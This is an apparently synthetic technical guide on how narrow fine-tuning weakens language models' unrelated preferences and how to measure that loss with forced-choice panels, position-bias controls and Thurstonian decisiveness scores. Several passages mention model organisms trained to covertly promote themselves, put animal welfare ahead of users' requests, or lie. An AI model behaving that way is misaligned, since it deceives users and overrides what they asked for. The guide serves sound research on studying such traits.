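# How narrow fine-tuning weakens a language model's general preferences, and how to measure and prevent it

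## What narrow fine-tuning can do to a model's preferences

A language model asked to choose between two unrelated things usually has a consistent preference. For example, it may choose a public library over a sports car in nine samples out of ten. Narrow fine-tuning is further training on data about one task, trait, claim or behaviour. It often weakens these preferences, so the model's choices move closer to 50/50 even on questions unrelated to the training data.

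Direct evidence for this is recent and limited. Arcadia Alignment's informal note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* described the effect in June 2026. Four months later, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured it under tighter controls in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They found that one common kind of narrow training roughly halved the sharpness of preferences in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight chat model. Far more research covers related side effects, such as lower benchmark scores or self-contradiction, but it bears on preferences only indirectly.

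### How a chat model comes about

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but doesn't reliably answer questions. Assistant training, which most papers call post-training, then teaches it to follow instructions. This stage usually begins with example conversations, followed by methods that favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

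Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on examples, each pairing an instruction $x$ with a good response $y$. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make each response more probable. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity to minimise as $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the response. The formula has no term for questions outside the training examples, so if the examples are all about tax, any change in the model's answers about libraries or sports cars is a by-product.

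Many fine-tuners use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them, called an adapter. The tuned model replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $r$ (the rank) is their shared narrow dimension, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, a rank-64 adapter has 640,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million. A small adapter can still do a lot of harm, since the halving that Nutter and colleagues measured came from rank-64 adapters.

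Papers use "base model" in two ways. Nutter and colleagues use it for the model after pre-training only. Arcadia Alignment and *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) use it for the finished assistant that is then given narrow training. So "the fine-tuned model falls below its base" means different things in different papers. From here on, *pre-trained checkpoint* means the model after pre-training alone, and *starting model* means the model just before narrow training, which is usually already an assistant.

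### Training on invented documents

Narrow training data can consist of conversations, such as requests for code that are always answered with insecure code, or of documents. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers generate texts that treat a false claim or an unusual behaviour as an everyday fact, then train the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pre-training. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) therefore classifies the method as continued pre-training.

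*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a pipeline for training a model on generated documents. The researchers first write a "universe context", a description of a fictional state of affairs, and 11 key facts about it. For each fact they generate 75 types of document, and for each type 40 ideas for particular documents, which makes 33,000 ideas. They turn each idea into between one and ten finished documents, then train the model on the whole collection once, using a rank-64 adapter.

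For each behaviour, Nutter and colleagues had a corpus of about 40,000 documents, or 13 to 14 million tokens. Together, the documents describe a world in which a language model called PRISM-4 exists and behaves in a particular way, such as covertly promoting itself or putting animal welfare ahead of what the user asked for. One document is a business letter dated 15 September 2025 from the billing department of the fictitious Nexus Research Institute, which runs PRISM-4. It is addressed to a Dr. Elena Rodriguez at Stanford, who has disputed $12,750 in charges for grant proposals from the model. The letter has no user and no question to answer, and would teach a model very little on its own. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) report in *Believe It or Not* that synthetic documents often implant beliefs that behave like genuine ones, though not always.

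Much of this training is done to make *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give an unwanted trait in order to study it. Researchers often use them to test interpretability tools, which are used to examine a model's internals and work out what it has learned. Because the researchers know which trait they planted, they can check whether a tool finds it. They mostly judge an organism by how often the trait appears, but this measure can miss changes in the model's other behavior. Wang and colleagues compare two organisms that each showed the same planted quirk 71% of the time. On ordinary chat questions, one answered normally and the other started repeating itself.

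### What the word "preference" covers

Saying that a model prefers libraries to sports cars means that it consistently chooses the library when asked many times, with the options in either order. It doesn't imply that the model has feelings about libraries or wants more of them. Bhatia and colleagues treat values similarly, defining a model's value on immigration as the average probabilities that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. They compare this to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose.

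Language models' choices are less consistent than the word "preferences" suggests. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models on 100 ladders of seven graded tiers, where a coherent model should favour each tier more strongly than the one below. A statistical test found an ordered trend in 77.2% of cases, but strict step-by-step order held only 59.5% of the time on average, and about 10% for the worst model. Models' stated choices also don't reliably predict their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had models compete at tasks to win funding for an outcome they ranked either high or low, and reports a gap between the rankings and the behaviour.

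It is also possible that the model never had a preference between the options. A forced choice still requires it to pick one, and it may do so based on weak cues in the wording. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o, when given a neutral option, chose it in every comparison.

These are good reasons not to read much into any single choice, but they matter less when comparing a model's choices before and after training. If a model named the library nine times in ten before training on tax advice and only slightly more than half the time afterwards, something about the model has changed, whatever its original leaning was based on. The change is harder to interpret, because losing a leaning that rested on surface associations matters less than losing a settled priority.

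### Retained, shifted or flattened

Suppose an accountancy firm trains such a model on tax advice and then offers it the library and the car again. We can distinguish three outcomes.

| | Picks the library | Picks the sports car | Strength of the preference (0 = even split, 1 = certain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Retained | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Shifted | 10% | 90% | 0.8 |
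| Flattened | 55% | 45% | 0.1 |

Only the flattened model has lost *decisiveness*, the average strength of its choices over many pairs of items. The shifted model chooses as strongly as before, though it might alarm its owners more because its preference has reversed on something the training didn't cover. Nutter and colleagues make the same distinction between what a model prefers, which training may legitimately change, and how consistently it expresses those preferences.

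Fine-tuning can reverse a preference and weaken it at the same time. If a model ends up choosing the car 60% of the time, its preference has reversed and its strength has fallen to 0.2. A single pair is little evidence of whether the model's preferences have weakened in general, because some may strengthen while others weaken.

Lost knowledge, refusal and hedged prose can all look like flattening. Lost knowledge is the easiest to rule out, because the tax model can still explain what a public library does and roughly what a sports car costs, even though it no longer favours one over the other. A model that refuses to choose hasn't expressed any split between the options. A model that hedges may write in an essay that libraries and cars both have their merits, yet name the library nine times in ten when it has to give a one-word answer. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) offers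 a useful way to separate such changes by sorting a model's behaviour into what it *can* do when prompted ideally, what it *will* do by default (including how readily it answers and how much it hedges), and *how* reliably it follows instructions and formats.

A change of values is the most likely to cause confusion, because a model can become more neutral without becoming less definite. Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. When trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the same model became more supportive of immigration but hardly more neutral. These runs started from a pre-trained checkpoint and used broad data, so they don't test narrow fine-tuning, but they do show that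 neutrality can be a stance. A model that stays neutral on immigration every time has a stable position, unlike one that supports it in half its answers and opposes it in the other half.

Graham and colleagues measured the second pattern, contradiction between one sample and the next. They asked gpt-4.1 "Who are you? Describe yourself." twenty times and got the same position every time. A version fine-tuned on insecure code gave answers that fell into five incompatible identities. Their questions are open-ended and leave little room for indifference, so the result can't be explained by a forced choice between options the model has no preference between. This inconsistency is related to flattened preferences but doesn't measure them, because a model could give contradictory descriptions of itself and still have firm preferences about libraries.

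### Why benchmark scores can hold while preferences fade

Researchers have known since at least McCloskey and Cohen's work in 1989 that a neural network can lose earlier abilities when it trains on something new, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In the classic experiments, they trained a network on one task, then on another, and then tested it on the first again. The usual remedies were to penalize changes to the weights, replay old data, or design the network to protect what it had already learned. Researchers measured success by accuracy on the old tasks.

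Studies of language models adopted that measure, but Thede and colleagues argue that it is too narrow. After they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of legal and general data, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, and by 0.7% on a test of instruction-following. Its performance across languages fell by 16.4%, damage that the other two tests alone would not have revealed. Their own suite draws on 28 benchmarks but has no category for choices between unrelated things, so it could miss a flattened preference.

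Fine-tuning can weaken a model's preferences without changing its exam scores, partly because the scores depend only on the model's top answer. If training lowers the probability the model gives the right option from 95% to 60%, that option is still the top answer and the score stays the same. A measure of preference strength is calculated from the probabilities themselves, so it would show the drop.

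Nutter and colleagues hypothesize a further cause, that training on synthetic documents interferes with the assistant training that made the model coherent. If so, the model could lose its preferences but keep facts from pre-training. The arithmetic would apply to any model whose answers soften, but this hypothesis needs evidence from training at different stages, which they later collected.

Narrow fine-tuning can lower benchmark scores. Arcadia Alignment found that scores on MMLU, an older and easier knowledge exam, mostly held up, but instruction-following dropped considerably. Most of the narrow fine-tunes that Graham and colleagues examined kept their scores on school mathematics, but the two most self-contradictory models lost 16 and 20 points. General damage to those two models may explain some of their incoherence.

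### Who has reason to care

The side effects of narrow fine-tuning matter most to researchers who study traits trained into models. Nutter and colleagues give the example of a team that trains a model to lie about one subject and then finds it lying about others. The spread of lying might reveal something about dishonesty, or it might be a side effect of the training method, and the team can't tell which from the experiment. Arcadia Alignment makes the more general point that a model organism is useful only to the extent that it resembles a model somebody might deploy.

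Not everyone agrees that this spoils existing work. One commenter on the note thought the loss of preference coherence might point to something real but found the other evidence of damage weak. The commenter argued that such side effects matter when model organisms serve as hard tests for auditors, but not much in studies of extreme characters or of misalignment that spreads from narrow data. That seems about right for experiments where the planted trait is so strong that nobody would mistake the organism for a normal assistant. It is less reassuring when researchers are studying what the model is trying to do, because any answer assumes that the model has fairly stable preferences.

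Weakened preferences also matter to people who adapt a model for a job and want the rest of its character unchanged. Thede and colleagues, several of whom work at Thomson Reuters, study the case where a company takes a model that someone else has aligned and trains it further for legal or medical work. The accountancy firm has no reason to care about the model's preferences about sports cars, but it might care what the model does as an agent when a task involves a trade-off that no tax example covered. Arcadia Alignment expects coherent preferences to be important for most useful agents and most dangerous ones, but did not test whether a model with flattened preferences does worse as an agent. The problem matters more directly to developers who use synthetic documents to instil good values, because they intend to release the model they train.

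## Building the forced-choice panel

A forced-choice panel is a fixed set of items. Researchers show a model two items at a time and ask it to pick one. Each pair yields a probability that the model chooses one item over the other. Researchers run the same panel before and after narrow training to measure how far those probabilities have moved towards 50/50.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for later panels. The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between 500 possible events and states of the world, to test whether each model's choices form a consistent ranking. The study was not designed to measure the effects of fine-tuning, so a before-and-after comparison needs some changes to the design.

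### Choosing the items

Each item on their list is a short sentence. Some describe gifts, such as "You receive a kayak" or "You receive $10". Others describe jobs ("You become a fry cook at McDonald's"), hours spent on a piece of work, government policies, or news ranging from a new species in the Amazon to a devastating asteroid impact. This variety helps distinguish a general loss of preferences from a change confined to one subject, which will affect only part of the panel.

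Nutter and colleagues used Arcadia Alignment's software and its bank of 500 items, which they describe as concepts. Their paper doesn't print the items, so anyone who wants comparable scores needs the bank itself, because the score depends on which items are in it. Almost any model will choose a kayak over an asteroid impact, and moderate flattening of its preferences would hardly change that choice. A choice between a kayak and an internet domain name may be close to even from the start, which leaves little preference to lose. A useful panel needs many pairs between these extremes.

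Items close to the narrow training data are also a problem. Mazeika and colleagues' list includes a national carbon tax in the United States. Training a model on tax advice might strengthen its preference for that item, which would hide losses on other items, or weaken it for reasons specific to tax. "You receive a horse" is a doubtful item for a model trained to care about animals. The item in which Japan grants citizenship to some AIs is doubtful for a model trained to promote itself.

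The simplest remedy is to remove such items from the panel for both models. Each item appears in 499 pairs, so removing 25 of the 500 items removes almost 10% of all pairs. Another option is to keep the items and score the pairs separately by whether neither, one or both items touch on the training subject, which shows whether the damage extends beyond that subject. Whoever sorts the items should do so before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to call an item "related" when its result is awkward.

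The items can also be tasks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that receiving a kayak is an unrealistic outcome for a language model. They offer the model a choice between two tasks and make it start on the one it picks. This gives the choice a consequence, but it complicates a before-and-after comparison, because a fine-tuned model might avoid a task it has become worse at. It also takes more compute, because the model has to write an answer and not just a letter. Short descriptions of events seem the better starting point for detecting flattened preferences.

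### Wording the question

Mazeika and colleagues begin their prompt by telling the model that "the following two options describe observations about the state of the world", then ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They list the two items as Option A and Option B and instruct the model to answer with only one of the letters. Requiring a letter rules out long, hedged answers and makes the choice easy for a program to read.

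To check whether the results depend on the wording, they rephrased the question, translated it into six other languages, added typing errors and replaced the option letters with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the question inside a long software-engineering prompt. The scores fitted to GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's choices correlated strongly across all these versions.

That is reassuring about the ranking, but less so about the strength of the preferences, because correlation ignores scale. If one wording halved every difference between items, the correlation with the original would still be perfect. The tests also used ordinary chat models, and a fine-tuned model could be more sensitive to wording. Researchers should therefore choose one wording and use it throughout. If possible, they can repeat the whole comparison with a second wording to see whether the loss is about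 the same size.

The system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's message, can change the ranking. In a separate experiment, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as various American politicians by adding a line such as "You are Joe Biden". The model's preferences when answering as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its preferences as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its preferences as Donald Trump. A system prompt that mentions PRISM-4 may bring out the character that a model organism learned from the PRISM-4 documents. An empty or neutral system prompt is better for measuring general preferences, as long as both models get the same one.

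Questions to a chat model also need its chat template, the fixed markup that separates the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply. Without it, the model may continue the question as text instead of answering it. Nutter and colleagues asked the reasoning version of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, whether various people and things existed. Before any narrow training, it gave real ones an average 77% probability of being real, compared with 94% for the version without reasoning. The figure unexpectedly rose after training on synthetic documents. They suspected that the chat format and the model's use of thinking tokens, the markup around its reasoning, were affecting the results, so they only compared results within the same checkpoint. Their questions tested beliefs, but a similar formatting problem could affect a preference panel that uses the same template.

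Researchers must also decide whether the model may reason before it answers. If it may, the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model gives its letter. The probability of "A" at that point is a poor estimate of how often the model would choose A if it started again, so researchers have to sample many complete answers. Turning reasoning off takes less compute and lets researchers read the first token's probabilities directly, but it may measure something different from what the model does in normal use. It can also leave a reasoning model in a format that it rarely saw in training.

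### Reading the answer

With access to the model's probabilities, one question is enough to get a graded answer. If the model gives the token "A" probability $p_A$ and the token "B" probability $p_B$, the normalised probability of choosing A is

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}.$$

For example, if "A" has probability 0.60 and "B" has 0.15, the normalised probability of A is 0.8. The calculation ignores the remaining 0.25, which belongs to other tokens, such as the first word of a refusal. Nutter and colleagues score their preference panel this way. The method needs only one run of the model per question and has no sampling noise.

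A weakness of this ratio is that it can look the same even when both letters are very unlikely. Probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002 also give 0.8, although the model would then start its reply with something else 99% of the time. Nutter and colleagues checked for this problem in their questions about whether people and things are real, which had answers such as "real" and "imaginary". In four of the seven phrasings on Qwen3-14B, and five of the seven on Llama-3.3-70B, the combined probability of the two answers was typically below 0.05.

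They then sampled eight replies to each question and had another model classify them. The token probabilities and the sampled replies mostly agreed about which models and groups of things scored higher, with a correlation of 0.974, but the levels could differ a lot. After ordinary training on synthetic documents, Qwen3-14B gave well-known fictional things a 53% chance of being real according to the token probabilities, and 30% according to the sampled replies. The gap should be smaller for a panel that demands a single letter, but researchers ought to check by recording $p_A+p_B$ for every question.

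Sampling works with any model that returns text, including models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues usually ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, the setting at which a model gives each answer as often as its own probabilities imply. Lower temperatures favour the likelier answer, and at temperature zero a 55% preference looks like a 100% preference. They report that their fitted scores barely changed with temperature, but they again measured this with a correlation, which wouldn't show whether preferences had become uniformly stronger.

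Ten answers per pair is also a small sample. A model with no preference will rarely split them exactly five to five, and on average its choices will appear to have a strength of about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. Estimating each pair separately from ten answers would therefore make a flattened model's preferences look stronger than they are. Fitting one statistical model to many pairs reduces this problem because the random leans in different pairs tend to cancel out. Token probabilities are better than sampled answers when they are available and the answer letters take up most of the probability. A small sampled subset can then serve as a check.

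### Answers that name neither option

Sampled replies sometimes contain no usable letter. The model may refuse, choose both options, or write about something else. Researchers can discard these replies or count each one as half a vote for each option, and which method they use can greatly change the result.

Suppose a starting model always gives a readable answer and chooses the library 90% of the time, a strength of 0.8. After training, 30% of its replies are unreadable, but it still chooses the library in 90% of the rest. Discarding the unreadable replies leaves the strength at 0.8. Counting them as half votes lowers the library's share to 78% and the strength to 0.56, which looks like a substantial loss of preference even though the problem is formatting. But discarding them could hide a real loss, because the model may be failing to answer precisely where it no longer has a preference.

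Nutter and colleagues met the same difficulty in their sampled belief questions. On Llama-3.3-70B, they compared two training methods by how strongly the models believed in made-up things. The classifier could settle only 32% of the replies under one method, against 71% under the other. The same method produced stronger belief however they treated the unclear replies, but the gap was 60 percentage points if they discarded them, 44 if they counted them as denials and 25 if they counted each as half an affirmation.

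The most informative practice for a preference panel is to exclude unreadable replies from the main figure, report how many there were for each model, and repeat the calculation with each unreadable reply counted as half a vote for each option. If the two figures differ widely, the panel can't give a precise estimate of the loss. Reading token probabilities has the same problem, because normalising over the two answer letters discards the probability of every other token. This is another reason to report the two letters' total probability before normalising.

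### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to pick the first option shown, or the second, regardless of its content. Mazeika and colleagues report that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, picking whichever came first. With $10,000 on offer, it chose the money in either order, and with $1,000, it chose the car.

They conclude that always answering "A" is a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. In their data, GPT-4o leaned towards A on close calls, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards B. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and their utility models predicted held-out choices better with this averaging across a wide range of language models.

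This supports averaging, but it doesn't prove that the models use the letter to signal indifference. A habit of answering "A" would also show most clearly when a model has no stronger preference between the options. Averaging gives 50/50 in either case.

Showing every pair in both orders doubles the number of questions, but it lets researchers measure the position bias for each pair and remove most of its effect. They should keep the result for each order as well as the average, because a model that always answers "A" and one that answers at random both average 0.5. An increase in position bias can also lower the average preference strength even if the model's underlying preferences haven't changed.

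Nutter and colleagues randomise the order instead. This gives them more distinct pairs for the same number of questions, and the ordering favours neither position across the whole panel. But the order shown can still bias the result for any single pair. If the model always answers "A", each pair looks like a certain preference for the item that came first, and one can only tell that it isn't by comparing it with many other pairs. They note that their confidence intervals don't correct for order effects.

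Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also randomise the order, but they estimate the position bias and remove it. Their statistical model gives each item a score $\beta$ and adds a constant $\alpha$ for the first position, so the probability of choosing the first option depends on $\beta_{\text{first}}-\beta_{\text{second}}+\alpha$. They found large position biases in several of their 20 language models. Using one constant for the whole panel assumes the bias is equally strong for every pair, which may not hold if it mostly affects pairs with similar scores.

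When the panel is used to compare a model before and after training, showing each pair in both orders seems worthwhile. If the total is fixed at 12,500 questions, this reduces the number of pairs from 12,500 to 6,250, which is still a large sample. None of these methods can distinguish a bias toward the first position from one toward the letter A, because the first option is always labeled A. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the labels and the order independently.

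### Choosing which pairs to ask

A panel of 500 items has $500 \times 499 / 2 = 124{,}750$ possible pairs. Smaller panels can cover every pair. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, had GPT-5.1 compare 144 teaching scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and asked about each pair ten times, five times in each order. That took 102,960 calls. The same procedure with 500 items would take about 1.25 million calls for each version of the model.

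Mazeika and colleagues reduce the number by choosing new pairs in the light of earlier answers, as follows.

1. Match every item with the same number of randomly chosen partners, and ask the model about those pairs.
2. Fit a utility model to the answers. This gives each item a score, and the further apart two scores are, the more one-sided the predicted choice.
3. For every pair not yet asked, calculate the difference between the two scores, and count how many comparisons the two items have had so far.
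4. Keep the pairs that are low on both measures. If there are too few, relax the two limits.
5. Draw a batch at random from these pairs, adding other random pairs if it is still too small. Ask the model about them, fit the scores again and return to step 3.

Suppose the first fit gives the library a score of 1.2, the sports car 1.1 and the kayak −0.8. The program will tend to pair the library with the car next, because their order is still in doubt, while the library's result against the kayak is already fairly predictable. The program also uses the count of earlier comparisons, which keeps it from using all its questions on a few closely matched items. Mazeika and colleagues found that choosing pairs this way predicts a model's choices better than choosing the same number of pairs at random.

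The panel that Nutter and colleagues ran consists of 12,500 comparisons over five rounds. In each round, every item gets five partners, which makes 2,500 comparisons. Each comparison involves two items, so an item takes part in about 50 on average. The comparisons cover at most a tenth of the possible pairs. Nutter and colleagues call the selection adaptive and take their set-up from Mazeika and colleagues, but they don't give the rule for picking partners.

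Adaptive selection requires far fewer questions, but it creates two problems for measuring preference strength. First, it favors pairs where the model's preference is close to even, so averaging the raw answers would make the model look less decisive than it is across the whole panel. Second, it chooses pairs based on the model's answers, so the starting model and the fine-tuned model answer different questions.

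Nutter and colleagues deal with both by using the fitted scores to predict the choice for all 124,750 pairs and averaging the predictions. The result then depends on how well the statistical model describes the choices. As a safeguard, researchers can draw 1,000 pairs at random before starting and ask both models about them in both orders. This adds only 2,000 questions per model and allows a direct comparison on identical pairs. Researchers should also skip an optional last step in Mazeika and colleagues' procedure, which fills in unasked pairs with the statistical model's confident predictions. Treating those predictions as answers could make the preferences look firmer than they are.

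### How other panels differ

Several other studies have built similar panels, but most of them compare different models or describe a single one.

| Panel | Items | Pairs asked | Reading the answer | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 events and states of the world | Adaptive selection | Ten samples per prompt | Both orders |
| Nutter and colleagues | 500 concepts | 12,500 comparisons, adaptive | Normalised token probabilities | Random |
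| Autenrieth | 144 teaching scenarios | All 10,296 | Ten samples per pair | Five samples in each order |
| Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, questions | 200 questions to answer | 900 | Letter on the first line, then the task | Random, with a fitted correction |
| Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, work tasks | 180 tasks from real occupations | 720 | Letter on the first line, then the task | Random, with a fitted correction |

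Nutter and colleagues ran the only one of these panels that measures what narrow training does to unrelated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also tested a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after training, but they were trying to change its preferences. They trained it on choices made by a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training and test questions came from the same set of 373 outcomes, so this result shows how well the model learned new preferences but gives little evidence about whether it kept its old ones.

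*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses panels of religions, animal species, countries and policies, which are too narrow a range for general preferences, but its check on the fitted scores is worth borrowing. Before using the results, the researchers tested whether the scores could predict choices left out of the fit, and required an accuracy of at least 85%. All 28 combinations of model and subject passed, the lowest at 88.9%. Running the same check on the model before fine-tuning shows whether it has a ranking that training could weaken. The fine-tuned model should not have to pass, because failing may be the effect under study.

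### Keeping everything else the same

The starting model and the fine-tuned model should get the same items, wording, option labels, system prompt and reasoning setting. The method of reading answers, the temperature, the number of samples and the treatment of unreadable replies also have to match. Both models have to run on the same software with the same numerical precision for their weights, because it isn't fair to compare a compressed copy of one with an uncompressed copy of the other. Researchers should run the starting model themselves, even if somebody has already published a score for it.

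With adaptive selection, the runs for both models should use the same selection rule and the same number of rounds and comparisons, even though the pairs will differ. Any fixed set of pairs should appear in the same orders for both models.

If the narrow training used a new chat template, the starting model and the fine-tuned model may each do badly with the other's template. Running both models with both templates takes four runs instead of two, but it shows how much of the difference between their results comes from the format.

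### A panel of six items

A very small panel for the model trained on tax advice could use these items, none of which concerns tax or accounting:

1. A public library opens in your town.
2. You receive a sports car.
3. Volunteers restore a neglected park.
4. You spend an afternoon learning a card game.
5. Astronomers discover a bright new comet.
6. A small theatre puts on a free play.

Six items make 15 pairs, so there is no need for adaptive selection. In both orders, that is 30 questions for each model. With an empty system prompt and reasoning turned off, one question would read:

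> Here are two possible events. Which would you prefer?
>
> Option A: A public library opens in your town.
>
> Option B: You receive a sports car.
>
> Reply with only "A" or "B".

The companion question swaps the two events and changes nothing else. The hypothetical readings below show how a model might answer both questions before and after the tax training.

| Model | Library shown as | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Normalised probability of the library |
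|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Starting model | B | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| After tax training | A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| After tax training | B | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

In every row the two letters have a combined probability of 0.80, so the model is as likely to choose one of them as before. The library's average probability over the two orders falls from 0.90 to 0.55, and the strength of the preference falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The gap between the orders grows from 0.10 to 0.40, so the position of the options now matters much more. A researcher who tested only one order would have seen either a mild weakening of the preference or a reversal.

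## Computing decisiveness and retention

A finished panel holds a probability for each pair of items, and researchers need to turn thousands of these into one number per model. The simplest way is to average the strength of the choices. If a model picks one item of a pair with probability $p$, the strength of that preference is $|2p-1|$, and the mean over the $n$ pairs in the panel is the raw decisiveness:

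$$D_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |2p_i - 1|$$

It doesn't matter which of the two items $p$ refers to, because 0.9 and 0.1 both give 0.8.

Researchers should average the probabilities from the two orders before they take the absolute value. In the hypothetical tax example, the trained model's probabilities for the library were 0.75 and 0.35. Averaging them first gives a strength of 0.1. Computing the strength in each order first gives 0.5 and 0.3, which average to 0.4, and most of that is position bias.

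### Why fit a statistical model

The raw score works well for six items, where one can ask about every pair. With 500 items and adaptive selection, the score partly depends on which pairs the program chose, and those differ between the starting model and the fine-tuned one. Random error also inflates the raw score, because a chance lean toward either item in a pair raises it.

A utility model reduces these problems by giving each item a single score, estimated from all of that item's comparisons. The scores put every item on the same scale and predict the language model's choice between any two items, including pairs it was never asked about. This method assumes that one set of scores describes those choices reasonably well.

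### The Thurstonian model

Most of the panels described so far use a model that goes back to L. L. Thurstone's work on comparative judgment in 1927. It treats an item's utility as a random draw from a bell curve:

$$U(o) \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(o), \sigma^2)$$

Here $\mu(o)$ is the average utility of item $o$, and $\sigma$ measures how much the utility varies from one draw to the next. For each question, one imagines drawing a fresh utility for both items and picking the item with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean $\mu(x)-\mu(y)$ and variance $2\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is therefore

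$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $g$ is the gap $\mu(x)-\mu(y)$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Nutter and colleagues fix $\sigma$ at 1 for every item. Some constraint is needed because doubling every $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the answers alone can't determine both. With $\sigma$ fixed, weaker preferences appear as values of $\mu$ that are closer together. Two items with equal $\mu$ are equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of 1, the item with the higher $\mu$ is chosen with probability 0.76, and with a gap of 2, 0.92.

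They then find the values of $\mu$ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. For graded answers, one can write the quantity to maximise as

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \left[p_{xy}\log P(x \succ y) + (1-p_{xy})\log\bigl(1-P(x \succ y)\bigr)\right],$$

where $p_{xy}$ is the measured probability and the sum runs over the pairs in the panel. An answer of 0.8 then counts as eight-tenths of a win for $x$ and two-tenths of a win for $y$. Only differences in $\mu$ matter, so it is usual to set their average to zero.

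An item that wins every comparison outright has no best finite $\mu$, because raising $\mu$ always improves the fit slightly. One remedy is to add a penalty on large scores, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues do when fitting the closely related Bradley-Terry model, which uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. A penalty lowers decisiveness by pulling all the scores towards zero, and its effect is stronger when there are few comparisons per item. Each question in their panel appears in only nine comparisons, whereas Nutter and colleagues use about 50 per item. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same penalty and the same number of comparisons for both models.

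Mazeika and colleagues give each item its own variance as well as its own mean:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

Giving each item its own variance suits items that a model treats erratically, such as one that sometimes beats strong favourites and sometimes loses to items near the bottom. But estimating both a mean and a variance for each item takes more data, and flattening can appear in either. Suppose the library has a $\mu$ of 1.5 and the sports car −0.5, both with a variance of 1, so the model picks the library 92% of the time. If training quadruples both variances and leaves the means alone, that falls to 76%. Comparing only the means would miss this change, so researchers have to calculate decisiveness from the full probabilities.

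### From utilities to μ-decisiveness

μ-decisiveness is the mean strength of the choices that the fitted model predicts, over the set $\mathcal{P}$ of all possible pairs:

$$D_\mu = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{P}} |2P(x \succ y)-1|$$

Arcadia Alignment reports the score on a scale from 0 to 1, while Nutter and colleagues multiply it by 100. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues calculate a similar "preference strength", the mean deviation of the fitted probabilities from indifference. If deviation means the distance from 0.5, preference strength can't exceed 0.5 and has to be doubled before it can be compared with μ-decisiveness.

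With $\sigma = 1$, each term simplifies to

$$|2P(x \succ y)-1| = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{|\mu(x)-\mu(y)|}{2}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, a standard curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. It is steep for small gaps and nearly flat for large ones. Halving a gap of 1 takes the strength from 0.52 to 0.28, but halving a gap of 4 only takes it from 0.995 to 0.84. The score is thus most sensitive to pairs where the starting model's preference was moderate.

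As a sanity check, Arcadia Alignment computed the score for models that had no narrow training. Within a family, more capable models scored higher. The score also rose with capability across families, though not steadily among the most capable models. Mazeika and colleagues found a similar pattern in average confidence, a simpler measure of the strength of a model's choices. These results make it less likely that the score is mostly noise, but they don't prove that it measures preferences alone, because more capable models may also be better at answering odd questions with a single letter.

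### An example with four items

Suppose the fit for a starting model gives utilities of 1.5 for the public library, 0.5 for restoring the park, −0.5 for the sports car and −1.5 for the afternoon learning a card game. Tax training then halves every utility.

| Pair | Gap before | Strength before | Gap after | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library, park | 1 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Park, sports car | 1 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
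| Sports car, card game | 1 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Library, sports car | 2 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Park, card game | 2 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.52 |
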